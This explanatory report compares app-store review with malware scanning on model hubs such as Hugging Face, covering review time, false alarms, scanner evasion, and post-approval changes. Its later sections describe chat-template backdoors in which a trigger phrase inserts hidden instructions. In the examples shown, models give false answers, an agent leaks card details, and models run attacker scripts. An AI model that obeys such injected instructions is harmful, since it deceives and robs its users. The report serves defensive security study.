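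Each reviewer's workload was about the same in 2009 as in 2021. Fortune's *40 staffers, 2 reviews, 8500 iPhone apps per week* (2009) describes 40 full-time reviewers handling 8,500 new apps and updates a week, with at least two people looking at each. That allowed about 11 minutes of staff time per submission, or less than six minutes per reviewer. Over the next 12 years, the numbers of submissions and reviewers both grew about twelvefold.

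Submissions then began to grow faster. Apple reviewed about 175,000 a week in 2025. If it still had only 500 reviewers, each would have handled 350 a week, or spent about seven minutes on each submission. This is only an illustration, because Apple has been hiring. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), an EU filing, lists 596 moderation staff. PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* gives 687 for 30 June 2026.

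| Period | Submissions a week | Staff | Average minutes per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8,500 | 40 | 11 |
| 2021 trial | 100,000 | 500 | 12 |
| 2024 | 150,000 | 500 | 8 |
| 2025 | 175,000 | 596 | 8 |
| Early 2026 | 200,000 | 687 | 8 |

The 2024 figures come from Apple's *App Store Risk Assessment Report* (2025). The last two rows are too generous because their staff totals include people who moderate advertisements and user ratings. Still, they suggest that hiring has prevented most of the expected fall since 2024. The average also doesn't account for specialists; for example, only one of the 687 moderators works in Latvian.

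Apple says AI development tools are driving a surge in submissions. After falling for most of the previous decade, the number of new apps rose 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*. In July, TechSpot (2026) reported that submissions had doubled in the first half of the year, mainly because of people with little or no coding experience. If updates also doubled, 687 reviewers would have less than five minutes for each submission.

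When submissions arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, either a queue builds up or each review gets shorter. Hiring is a slow remedy because new reviewers train for four to six weeks before they review any apps. In spring 2026, developers complained of longer waits. Apple denied that reviews were taking longer and told reporters that it processed 90% of submissions within 48 hours, with an average of 1.5 days. But Apple states on its website that it reviews 90% within 24 hours, so waits probably did grow, though an average of 1.5 days is far from a breakdown in the review process.

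Outsiders can see when app reviews are delayed, but not when they are rushed. PPC Land notes that Apple publishes no error rates for its automated tools, on the grounds that people make the final decisions. Without error rates for the whole process, nobody outside Apple can tell whether an eight-minute review misses more problems than a 12-minute one did.

A human decision doesn't guarantee much individual attention either. In the first half of 2026, Apple took 11.8 million moderation measures in the EU, mostly removing content and closing accounts for fraud. It says that software alone carried out none of the removals or account restrictions. The total comes to about 17,000 measures per moderator, or less than four minutes each even if the moderators had done nothing else, so they must have approved many in batches. Apple describes a similar process for user reviews, in which a moderator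 who notices a new kind of abuse can run an automated query to find more of it. Apps may get more careful treatment, but "a human reviews every submission" can mean anything from an hour's testing to a glance at a summary.

### Machine time on a hub

Automated checks don't face the same limit. Ali and Case timed their ModelShield system and found a median of 12.3 seconds per model. At that speed, one computer would take about 466 days to test all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, and a hundred computers could finish in under five days.

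That estimate is too low because it uses the median scan time. The total depends on the mean, which a few slow models can raise a lot. ModelShield's mean was 17.8 seconds, which brings the total to 674 machine-days, or nearly a week on 100 machines. The difference is much larger for PickleScan, a scanner that reads pickle files without running them. Its median of 0.07 seconds would give less than three machine-days for the whole hub, while its mean of 3.26 seconds gives 124.

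Large models would add to the checking time. The researchers capped each file at 5 GB and each test at 300 seconds, and they did not count download time. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Transferring it over a one-gigabit connection would take about 19 minutes, and it would not fit in the 16 GB of memory on the researchers' test machines. Hugging Face already has the files, but it would still need to move them to a computer large enough to run them. If 1% of repositories took an hour each, they would add about 1,360 machine-days and triple the total. A hundred machines would then need three weeks, which is still manageable for a company that hosts millions of models.

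The volume is harder for outside researchers to manage. For *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) listed 555,755 repositories on Hugging Face. Because of the computation involved, they downloaded only the 4,023 most popular for their study of file formats.

A hub also has to keep up with new uploads. news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's own analysis of January to August, when the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, or about 2,200 a day. By late November there were 3.27 million, so the recent rate is closer to 3,500 a day. The true number of uploads is higher because these totals exclude deleted repositories. TechInsights (2025) estimated 140 new models an hour in early 2025, or 3,360 a day. Hugging Face is growing quickly, but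 these figures show no sudden surge like the one Apple describes.

One copy of ModelShield can test about 4,856 models a day, more than the number of new repositories each day. In their main test, Ali and Case ran three virtual machines, one for each hub, on a single workstation. When they extended the Hugging Face scan to 19 August, they tested about 2,100 models a day, close to the rate at which the hub was growing.

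Hugging Face scans files again whenever an owner changes a repository, so new repositories are only part of the work. Repositories can also hold several models or several versions of one. The 4,023 that Casey and colleagues downloaded contained 22,834 model files, an average of more than five each. But even if all this made the workload ten times larger, eight copies of ModelShield running at the average speed could handle it.

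### Why most alarms are false

Handling the results is the harder problem, because most alarms are false when malicious models are rare. If one repository in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches every malicious one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, scanning a million repositories would yield 100 real finds and 9,999 false alarms.

A detector that catches everything can improve only by raising fewer false alarms. To get down to one false alarm per real find, it would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000 harmless repositories. The number of false alarms per real find is roughly the false-positive rate divided by the base rate.

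Several tests have measured the false-positive rates of tools that check models. The last column below shows what each rate would mean if one repository in 10,000 were malicious and the tool caught every malicious one.

| Tool | Harmless models wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | False alarms per real find |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 0 of 252 | 0% | 0 |
| Casey and colleagues' tracer | 72 of 12,959 | 0.56% | 56 |
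| Four static scanners together | 557 of 9,992 | 5.6% | 557 |
| PickleScan | 16 of 252 | 6.3% | 635 |
| ModelAudit, another static scanner | 91 of 252 | 36% | 3,611 |

The results on 252 models come from the PickleBall collection, which is harder for static scanners to classify correctly than a typical set of uploads. ModelAudit was one of four scanners that together wrongly flagged only 5.6% of ordinary Hugging Face models, so its rate on those models must have been far below 36%. ModelShield's perfect score also calls for some caution, because a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none in a sample of 252.

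Casey and colleagues also traced 12,973 models as they loaded and flagged any that performed certain operations, such as opening a network connection. They examined the 86 flagged models by hand and found that 14 were malicious and 72 were harmless. The tracer flagged only 0.56% of the harmless models in the sample, but 84% of its alarms were false because malicious models were rare, at about one in 930. If only one model in 10,000 had been malicious, the same error rate would have made about 98% of the alarms false.

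They also examined a random sample of 383 models and found nothing the tracer had missed. That is weak evidence, because malicious models are rare. Even if the tracer had missed as many as it caught, a sample of that size would probably have contained none of the missed ones.

### Following up the alarms

False alarms often have a shared cause, which makes them quicker to clear. All 72 of the harmless models that the tracer flagged had briefly opened a connection to the computer they were running on. A reviewer who works that out can dismiss all 72 together and change the rule. ModelScan's 16 false alarms on the PickleBall collection came from one Python function, `getattr`, which harmless models use routinely. But attackers can use `getattr` too, so removing it from the denylist would make some attacks easier to miss.

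Even without such shortcuts, the work would not need an enormous team. Hugging Face gains roughly 25,000 model repositories a week at the recent rate. If 5.6% of them set off an alarm and each alarm took 12 minutes to check, seven people could do the work. At a rate of 1%, it would take little more than one. Checking the roughly 51,700 flagged models reported by Protect AI would take five people about a year. Some files would take an expert much longer than 12 minutes, and changes to existing repositories would create more alarms, so the real team might have to be several times larger, but it would still be small next to Apple's.

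A second automatic test could reduce the work further. ModelShield could run all 565 models that the static scanners flagged in Ali and Case's test in less than three hours. A hub that dismissed the flags on every model ModelShield cleared would save its staff hundreds of checks but leave three malicious models online.

Having a person look at every upload would be a bigger job, but still a plausible one. At 12 minutes each, 25,000 new repositories a week would need about 125 reviewers. Apple receives about eight times as many submissions, although its total includes updates and the hub's doesn't. A team of 500 could review all 3.27 million existing repositories in about 33 weeks. The greater difficulty is that 12 minutes is enough to open an app and try its main features, but not to learn much about a large set of weights.

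So machine scanning can keep up with submissions, and their volume makes alarms laborious to follow up only when scanners are wrong too often. Volume limits human judgement most, because each new submission leaves reviewers less time for the others. A hub can ease that limit by concentrating on the models people use. In Hugging Face's analysis, 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. A team of around 21 people could review all of these in a year, spending an hour on each repository.

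Attackers could still operate below whatever threshold the hub chose. A review that began when downloads started to climb might have caught the fake copy of an OpenAI release long before it passed 200,000 downloads. But it would probably have missed the fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found, which had only 108.

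## Review depth: what scanners and reviewers examine

A longer review helps only if it covers the part of the submission that contains the threat. A scanner that lists the functions in a pickle file does not check the chat template beside it, however long it runs. App stores faced this problem early, when Google began testing apps automatically.

### Apps that behave well during the test

Google's *Android and Security* (2012) announced a service codenamed Bouncer for its app store, then called Android Market. Bouncer checked each new app for known malware, compared it with apps it had already analysed, and ran it on a simulated phone to look for hidden malicious behaviour. Developers did not have to wait for approval, so Android Market in 2012 worked much as Hugging Face does now.

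Four months later, Oberheide and Miller (2012), in *Dissecting the Android Bouncer*, explained how an app could recognise the simulated phone. According to Trend Micro's *A Look at Google Bouncer*, every simulated phone used the same account and had one contact and two photos, and each test lasted only five minutes. A malicious app could look for these signs and do nothing if it found them, or wait for the test to end. *Researchers point out ways to circumvent Google's Bouncer (w/ Video)* (2012) reports that the two researchers had told Google what they found.

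Google could easily give its simulated phones more contacts, but the time limit is harder to fix. Extending the test from five minutes to an hour would take twelve times as many machines, and an attacker could respond by changing one number in the app to make it wait longer.

Static analysis avoids this problem, but it can fail on code that is encrypted or that the app assembles only while running. Trend Micro thought Bouncer did no static analysis, which is hard to reconcile with Google's account of a check for known malware. Even if Google was right, that check would have helped little against new malware, which only had to pass the five-minute test.

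Human reviewers mostly see an app's screens. In an eight-minute review, they can notice that a torch app asks for access to contacts. They are much less likely to see what an app sends in the background, or to reach a feature that appears only in another country or after a week of use. An app may also be able to recognise a reviewer, because Apple asks developers to supply a login for the review and the developer's server can tell when that account is in use.

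### Comparing apps with one another

*Finding Unknown Malice in 10 Seconds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes MassVet, a research system that found malicious apps without running them or knowing in advance what the malware looked like. It exploited Android malware makers' habit of adding malicious code to a popular app and publishing the result under another name. They often added the same code to many different apps.

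MassVet compared each new app with the apps already in a market. If two apps had very similar screens, one was probably a copy of the other, so MassVet looked for code that appeared in only one of them. If two apps seemed unrelated, it looked for code they shared. It ignored public software libraries, which many harmless apps have in common, and treated any remaining code as suspicious.

Suppose a market already has a torch app and a chess game, and someone submits a copy of the torch app with an added routine that sends expensive text messages. The first comparison isolates that routine. If the same person later adds it to a copy of the chess game, the second comparison shows that two unrelated apps share it.

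The researchers tested MassVet on nearly 1.2 million apps from 33 markets. It took less than ten seconds per app and found more than 100,000 malicious ones, including over 20 that were probably new kinds of malware. It detected more than any of the 54 antivirus scanners then on VirusTotal. Because MassVet looks for suspicious differences and matches between apps, it can miss malicious code that an attacker uses only once, in an original app.

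Google now reports more than 10,000 safety checks per app, but it doesn't disclose how long a test run lasts or how realistic the test phone is. It has a good reason to keep such details private, since attackers could use them as they could with Bouncer, but the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the depth of its review.

### When a scanner and a loader read a file differently

Model scanners can also miss malicious code because they are separate from the programs that load the models, and the two may not read a file the same way. If the scanner can't finish reading a file that the loader accepts, even undisguised malicious code can get through.

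ReversingLabs, a security company, found two such models on Hugging Face in January 2025. Both contained code that would connect to an attacker's server and give the attacker control of the computer. The code was at the start of the pickle file, and the file was broken shortly after it. Python follows pickle instructions as it reads them, so it would run the malicious code before reaching the broken part and stopping with an error. Picklescan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face used to check pickle files, looked for dangerous functions only after confirming that the whole file was valid.

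The researchers confirmed this with their own pickle file, which wrote harmless text to disk when loaded. Picklescan flagged the intact version. When they broke the file near its end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, and loading the file still wrote the text.

The two models also used a different type of compression from the one PyTorch expects, which ReversingLabs thought was probably why Picklescan had not flagged them. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them for the same reason, so they would have been hard to use in an attack and looked more like a test of the technique. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

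That change fixed one mismatch, but others remain. Ali and Case collected 15 ways to replace a well-known dangerous function with another that does the same job and 10 ways to package a malicious pickle file. They tested four static scanners and ModelShield on both sets.

| Tool | Replaced functions detected (of 15) | Packaging methods detected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 2 |
| PickleScan | 11 | 3 |
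| Fickling | 15 | 3 |
| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 |
| ModelShield | 15 | 10 |

The static scanners handled unfamiliar functions much better than unfamiliar packaging. Five of the ten packages were compressed files in Joblib format, which is often used for scikit-learn models, and all four scanners missed all five. The ordinary loader decompresses these files automatically.

A hub could prevent many of these failures by refusing any file that its scanner can't read to the end. App stores already reject apps that crash. The rule would also block some harmless models in unusual formats, but their owners could resave them in a common one.

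### Looking at the mix of instructions

Even when a scanner reads a pickle file correctly, the names of the functions in it show little about how the file uses them. According to Ohayon and colleagues, about 98% of the pickle files that Hugging Face's scanners flag as unsafe are false alarms. They also describe the opposite error, a malicious file on the hub that nearly all the scanners passed. It imported what looked like the usual functions for a scikit-learn model but ran a system command when loaded.

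Their own scanner, SafePickle, ignores the names. Pickle has 68 kinds of instruction, and SafePickle calculates the share of a file's instructions that belongs to each kind. The researchers trained a classifier on these shares from 648 harmless and 79 malicious Hugging Face files. Rebuilding a real model takes many instructions, whereas a file made only to run a command needs very few, so the shares often differ.

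In a test on files from the same collection, the best version of SafePickle caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. On the PickleBall collection, without retraining, it caught 93% but wrongly flagged 39%. The researchers emphasise the F1 score, which falls when a tool misses malicious files or flags harmless ones, and report 81% for SafePickle and 76% for PickleBall's restricted loader. However, with 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, the usual version of the score is about 59% for SafePickle, which is worse than PickleBall's 76%. The paper may have used different versions of the score for the two tools.

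SafePickle is still useful as an extra check because it scans a file in less than a thousandth of a second and caught all nine samples that the researchers rebuilt from a study of ways to evade scanners. It should be weakest against an attacker who adds one malicious instruction to a large, working model, because that barely changes the proportions of different instructions in the file.

### How ModelShield watches a model

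ModelShield avoids many of these problems because it evaluates a model by its requests to the operating system, known as system calls. But loading a harmless model can produce thousands of these calls, nearly all of them from the software library. Ali and Case argue that earlier dynamic tools raised so many false alarms because they could not identify which calls the model itself had caused.

ModelShield first identifies the file's format, chooses one of five prepared software environments and creates a suitable input, such as a random image for an image model. It then replaces the library's loading function with one that also attaches an ID number to the operation. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records that number with every system call that follows. If the model starts another process, the new process carries a linked number.

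In one real attack, a fake Qwen2 model started a chain of processes, and only the last one contacted the attacker's server. A tool that recorded only this connection might not have linked it to the model. ModelShield could trace the connection back through the chain to the moment when the library loaded the file.

The last step is to compare the recorded calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Each pattern is a sequence of steps, such as opening a file that contains a private login key, reading it, connecting to an outside server and sending data. Further conditions link the steps, and for some patterns the amount sent must roughly match the amount read. Without these conditions, a harmless model that read a settings file and then downloaded its weights might be mistaken for one that steals data. The patterns fall into eight groups, including remote control, ransomware and cryptocurrency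 mining, but 83 of the 195 patterns concern stolen information.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had cleared and asked it to look for anything suspicious. It found a model that ran a system command, and the researchers added a pattern for it, which brought the total to 195. GPT-5.5 also produced false alarms, so a person had to check its findings.

ModelShield detected all 25 variants in the table above and all four attacks that misused ordinary TensorFlow operations, 29 in total. Two of the static scanners flagged some of these four attacks, but they gave the same warnings about harmless models, so the researchers did not count those warnings as detections.

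All 25 pickle variants behind the perfect score tried to read a private login key, and they differed only in how they delivered the code. The result is strong evidence that disguising a file doesn't help an attacker once the code runs, but it doesn't show much about whether the 195 patterns cover every kind of harm.

Like Bouncer, ModelShield can miss malicious code that stays inactive during the test. The code can't detect the monitor in the kernel, but it can examine the machine it is running on. In the PickleBall collection, ModelShield missed four Windows-only files and five that needed software the test machine lacked. It caught those five once the researchers installed the software.

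Testing a model in use as well as during loading catches some delayed attacks. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, 19 did nothing harmful until they were in use. DynaHug, another dynamic tool, monitors only the loading of PyTorch models and could have covered just five of the 41.

### What the comparison on 41 models can show

Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on those 41 models, and ModelScan detected only 29% of them. The table compares these results with those from the 84 malicious files in the PickleBall collection.

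| Tool | ModelShield's 41 models | PickleBall's 84 malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) |

ModelShield ranks first on the collection of 41 models and next to last on the other. Its score on the 41 had to be 100%, because that collection contains only models it had found. Any malicious model it missed is absent, including those a static scanner would have caught.

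Suppose a hub has 100 malicious models. One tool finds 50 of them and another finds 60, including 30 that the first tool also found. If researchers test both tools on the first tool's finds, the first scores 100% and the second scores 60%, or 30 of 50. If they use the second tool's finds, the second scores 100% and the first scores 50%, or 30 of 60. Neither test shows that the second tool found more of the 100.

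The researchers checked 10,000 models with static scanners, and ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious ones. This check has the opposite bias because it covers only what static scanners can find. The PickleBall results are a better guide to how the tools compare, although many of the files that ModelShield missed there do nothing harmful.

The choice of models is unfair to the static scanners in another way. Of the 41 models, 24 have "bypass" in their names, and nine of those names also include "ModelScan". ModelScan's 29% is therefore closer to a measure of how it performs against people who have studied it than against typical malware. That is still useful to know, because scanners such as ModelScan are free to download and a serious attacker can test a file before uploading it.

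Fickling's 2% has a simpler cause, which is that it could not open the archives PyTorch uses for its models. It also flagged all 252 harmless files.

The results support using static and dynamic scanners together, as Ali and Case recommend, though some attacks are easier to spot. The fake Qwen2 model's weights file was only 10.2 KB, when it should have been about 300 MB. A hub could have caught it by comparing the file's size with the size expected for the model the repository claimed to contain.

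### Large files and hidden data

All these tools can check only the files they open. Cornelißen, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the hub's malware scanner checks only files under 2 GB. However, the July 2026 documentation says that every file is scanned, and Cisco, which provides the scanning, also described it as covering every public file. If the limit does apply, the scanner would skip many of the models that people run at home, since a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even when compressed to half a byte per parameter.

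A scanner may also read only part of a file. In one of the two GGUF models with a hidden Windows program, Düzgün found about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that checked only the end of the file would have missed it. In the other model, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus signatures rely on. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live files.

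### Instructions in the chat template

Chat templates are harder for ordinary scanners to judge because a malicious one can work without malware. An older attack used templates to run code on the user's computer, but JFrog notes that the only publicly known case depended on a flaw in one library, which its developers have since fixed. The newer attacks only add text to what the model reads, which is a template's normal function, so there is no software flaw to fix.

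Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested backdoored templates on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They left the weights unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to each template. When a user's message contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers.

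They asked the models 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. The models averaged about 90% accuracy with the original template. Neither the phrase nor the altered template made much difference alone, but together they cut accuracy to 15%. The wrong answers were easy to believe. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model changed its answer from a priest to a doctor.

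In a second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address the attacker had chosen. Models included it in about 90% of attempts when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger.

The researchers also tested the attack in four of the programs that people use to run models. They used only three of the 18 models for this test, but the attack worked about equally well in all four programs, so switching programs is unlikely to help.

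The attack is more serious when the model controls an AI agent. The researchers had a web-browsing agent buy two items from a mock shop. The wording of the payment form triggered the attack, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached a payment form.

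These are small numbers, but the researchers also ran the attack on two standard tests for agents. In one, AgentDojo, two models followed the hidden instruction in 61% and 69% of triggered tasks, and almost never without the trigger. A third model, Qwen3-8B, followed it in 19% of triggered tasks. The researchers did not take this lower rate as a sign of safety, because the model often focused on the user's request or ran out of space for its reasoning.

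Defences against malicious text in emails and web pages had little effect because they check for instructions that arrive from outside, and this attack's instruction comes from the template. In the second test, one defence reduced the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and a completed scan of one of them raised no warning. The scanners were working correctly, but they look for malware and dangerous code, and the template contained neither. ModelShield would be no better at detecting the problem, since the template only changes text. According to a conference abstract from OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, the scans can make matters worse, because a clean result reassures users about a file whose template nobody checked.

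### The timdedid models

By November 2026, someone had used this method outside the laboratory. Three of the five malicious models Düzgün found came from an account named timdedid. According to ThreatRoundup, they were identical copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and people had downloaded them 482 times.

A message containing the phrase "What is" triggered a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Cornelißen points out that the instruction would work only if the model followed it and the agent had permission to run commands. People who only chatted with the model were not at risk from the script. Nobody has recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown.

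The trigger "What is" made the attack likely to start quickly but also easy to detect, because almost any set of ordinary questions would include it. A hub can apply a template to sample conversations without loading the model, then check whether the result contains instructions that were not in the conversations. This test would probably miss a rarer trigger, such as "make it production ready", which Fogel and colleagues used against a coding agent.

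Even a rare trigger is visible to anyone who reads the template, unlike a backdoor in the weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* argues that the obstacle is practical, because people don't yet treat templates as relevant to security. The company employs two of the researchers behind the 18-model study and has a commercial interest in the problem, but the small number of different templates supports its point. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 different templates. At 12 minutes each, one person could read them all in about 16 weeks. After that, the hub would need to review only new templates.

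Reviewers would have to read the template in the file that users download. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the downloaded file contains a different one.

Software could do much of the reading by comparing each template with the original developer's version, much as MassVet compared an altered app with the one it copied. However, many companies change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions or safety rules, so a difference does not prove an attack. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking more specifically for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then add a system instruction. This check would have caught the altered models in their study, although an attacker could disguise the code. Before publishing, they reported the problem to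 Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a popular program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

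## Delay: unknown threats and changes made after approval

A single check, however thorough, can't protect users from new kinds of attack or from changes the developer may make after approval. A scanner can test a file only against the attacks its makers know about at the time, so a new kind gets through until somebody discovers it. If Hugging Face began checking chat templates tomorrow, it would still be too late for anyone who had already downloaded a malicious one.

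### From a new threat to a signature

Before a signature exists, someone has to notice the malicious software, perhaps because a victim complains or an automated test shows odd behaviour. An analyst then works out what the software does and records a pattern that matches it but not harmless software. The security company sends this signature to its scanners, which have to check the file again because their earlier result was clean. People can keep installing the software until that second check.

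*A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2022) describes how the security company NortonLifeLock checks Android apps for harmful behaviour. The company examines apps from many markets with static and dynamic analysis and adds the harmful behaviour it finds to its detection engine. When a customer installs an app, the phone sends the company details that include the app's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and the company's servers return a verdict. If the phone is offline, it uses stored signatures instead. The company also re-examines apps periodically and uses machine learning to assess unfamiliar ones, which can shorten the wait for a signature.

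With this arrangement, a new verdict can reach an online phone almost immediately, but discovering the threat is likely to take much longer. If a malicious app circulates for a month before anyone detects it, sending out the signature in an hour instead of a day makes little difference to the number of victims.

### How long harmful apps stay available

Shen and colleagues used records from 11.7 million devices of NortonLifeLock customers, covering January 2019 to February 2020. The paper's summary reports 8.8 million detections a day, but its detailed figures are about 8 million records a day and 8.8 million different app files in total. As in the 2019 study of 12 million phones, a file counted as harmful if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, so the harmful files include adware.

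The study had no access to the markets' own records, so it used installation dates from phones to estimate how long harmful apps stayed available. For example, if the first recorded installation of an app from Google Play was on 1 March and the last was on 15 May, the app must have been available there for at least 75 days. By this measure, harmful apps lasted an average of 77 days on Google Play and 34 days on third-party markets.

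The records begin when NortonLifeLock first detected an app, so these figures measure how long the app stayed in the store after at least one security company could identify it, rather than signature lag. Google may not have known about the detection, or may have disagreed with it. Some of the software in the study contained an advertising library from one of Google's preferred partners. But malware lasted about 79 days on Google Play and nuisance apps about 77, so disagreement over advertising can't be the whole explanation.

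The comparison between markets is less reliable because apps with few recorded installs can seem to disappear sooner than they did. An app available for 90 days in a small market might have only two recorded installs, ten days apart, and so seem to have lasted only ten days. With thousands of recorded installs, the first and last sightings will be close to the dates when the app appeared and disappeared. Google Play had the most users in the data, so this effect alone would make its apps seem to last longer. Shen and colleagues also suggest that Google may give developers more time to remove an offending library.

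The stores did act in most cases. About 74,000 of the 81,000 harmful files from Google Play (91%) had stopped appearing in new installs by the end of January 2020, and the rates for the other five markets in the study were similar or slightly higher. The researchers counted these files as removed, although some may have stayed on sale without anyone in the sample installing them.

### Delays on Hugging Face

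The clearest example of a delay on Hugging Face is the fake Qwen2 model that Ali and Case found with ModelShield. An attacker uploaded it on 27 March 2026 with a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer open a connection that lets the attacker control it. The model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when ModelShield detected it. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, every scanner result on the site at that point was either "No issue" or "Queued". Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the researchers' report, so it may have been available for about five days.

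The attacker had put the reverse shell in an old type of package that PyTorch still opens but many scanners cannot read. Reverse shells are an old technique and the command itself was plainly readable, so a new signature would not have solved the problem. Someone had to change the scanners themselves, which can take longer than adding a pattern to a list.

ModelShield later caught a fake MiniLM model one hour after its upload and a fake Llama model after three hours. The MiniLM model already had 126 downloads, more than the fake Qwen2 model had received in three days. Few people could have found an unknown model and decided to use it within an hour, so automated programs probably made many of those downloads.

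Another attack, which Antipov (2026) describes in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, lasted much longer. It began in September 2026 and used 31 malicious Hugging Face repositories that posed as small Qwen2 test models. Their code secretly mined cryptocurrency, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. By 28 October, the most popular repository had 28,412 downloads, and Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it. Pluto Security found the first group of repositories partly by luck, because the attacker had left backup files in a test account.

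These examples are too few to show whether hubs find malicious uploads faster than app stores do. The one-hour and three-hour cases were quick because ModelShield was already checking new uploads. The sample also can't include attacks that nobody has found. The hub delays are counted from the upload, while the 77-day average is counted from the first detection, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

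### Apps that change after approval

Scanners can eventually detect a malicious file that stays the same, once they have a signature for it. Bait-and-switch apps are harder to deal with because users get something that reviewers never saw. If the developer makes the change through an update, the store has another chance to review it. But an approved app can also load content from the developer's server. A calculator might work normally during review, then open a fake investment site a week later because the developer changed a setting on the server.

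In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps because their developers had changed them after approval to commit financial fraud. It also rejected more than 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since one counts apps and the other counts submissions, and some hidden features are harmless. Still, they suggest that Apple discovers much of this deception only after approval. Apple doesn't report how long the removed apps had been available or how many people they defrauded, which would better measure the damage.

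Bitdefender's *Hundreds of Malicious Google Play-Hosted Apps Bypassed Android 13 Security With Ease* describes the same problem on Google Play, in a campaign of at least 331 apps with more than 60 million downloads. Some of the apps were harmless when Google approved them, and the attackers altered them later. The apps showed intrusive advertisements, and some directed users to sites that tried to steal their details. Fifteen were still on Google Play when the research ended.

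Shen and colleagues found 1,349 Google Play apps that had changed from one family of unwanted software to another. These apps were available for an average of 250 days, more than three times the overall average, and changed family about every 66 days. The researchers suggest developers make these changes to keep ahead of Google's checks. That is plausible, but the causation may run the other way, because an app that stays available longer has more time to change. Some developers may also have only replaced one advertising library with another.

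### Early Access and missing reviews

When an app changes after approval, its users may notice before the store does. They can warn others in public reviews, and Apple told the London tribunal that it uses ratings and complaints to monitor apps it has approved. Google Play's Early Access programme lets developers release unfinished apps and collect feedback, but it doesn't allow the public ratings and reviews that could warn other users. This restriction is meant to protect developers from low scores for faults they haven't yet had time to fix.

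*Google Play's Early Access program may be exploited by potentially deceptive apps* (Stahie, 2026) presents Bitdefender's concern that dishonest developers are taking advantage of the program. The company examined Google Play apps that its customers had installed and found thousands in Early Access, some of which appeared to be fake casinos, trademark copies or misleading utilities. Many promised money. A typical app gives generous virtual rewards at first, then slows them as the user approaches the amount needed for a withdrawal. It shows one advertisement after another and never pays out. In a normal listing, one-star reviews would soon warn other people.

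Some developers also changed their listings after publication. Developers listed at least two games as "Grand Theft Auto V (Early Access)" and renamed them once Google's search engine had indexed them. One of these copycat games had more than a million claimed downloads.

Bitdefender's evidence supports the concern, but the company did not report what share of Early Access apps were deceptive or compare them with ordinary apps, and it worded many of its findings cautiously. Google told Bitdefender it was investigating. Reviews are an imperfect defence, because dishonest developers can buy them. In 2025, Apple blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews out of more than 1.3 billion it processed.

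### The Mir2k models

On Hugging Face, the Mir2k campaign used both kinds of delay. According to ThreatRoundup, a new account named Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November 2026. Twelve were empty and named after models people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably to attract anyone who later searched for them. The other two were for altered versions of existing models, advertised as "uncensored".

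The account uploaded the first of these on 22 November and the second on 24 November. Both files contained a Windows program hidden after the weights, but their chat templates were clean. The program could steal browser passwords, watch the user through a webcam and mine cryptocurrency, but at this stage nothing in the files would lead anyone to start it.

On 26 November, the account replaced both templates. The models then began every answer with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. Faisal reports that the account replaced the templates again about nine hours later. The second version worked on more computers because it no longer depended on where the user had saved the model.

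Düzgün scanned the hub that day and published the findings on 27 November, when the models were still online. By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled them, along with the three malicious models from the timdedid account. People or automated programs had by then downloaded the five models 2,807 times, up from 2,428 at Düzgün's count.

The attack was therefore fully active for about two days. Hugging Face could have stopped it earlier, because the hidden program was there from the first upload and a GGUF file's header shows where the weights should end. Under Hugging Face's rules, each later edit should also have triggered a new scan, but a new scan is of little use if it misses the same things as the first.

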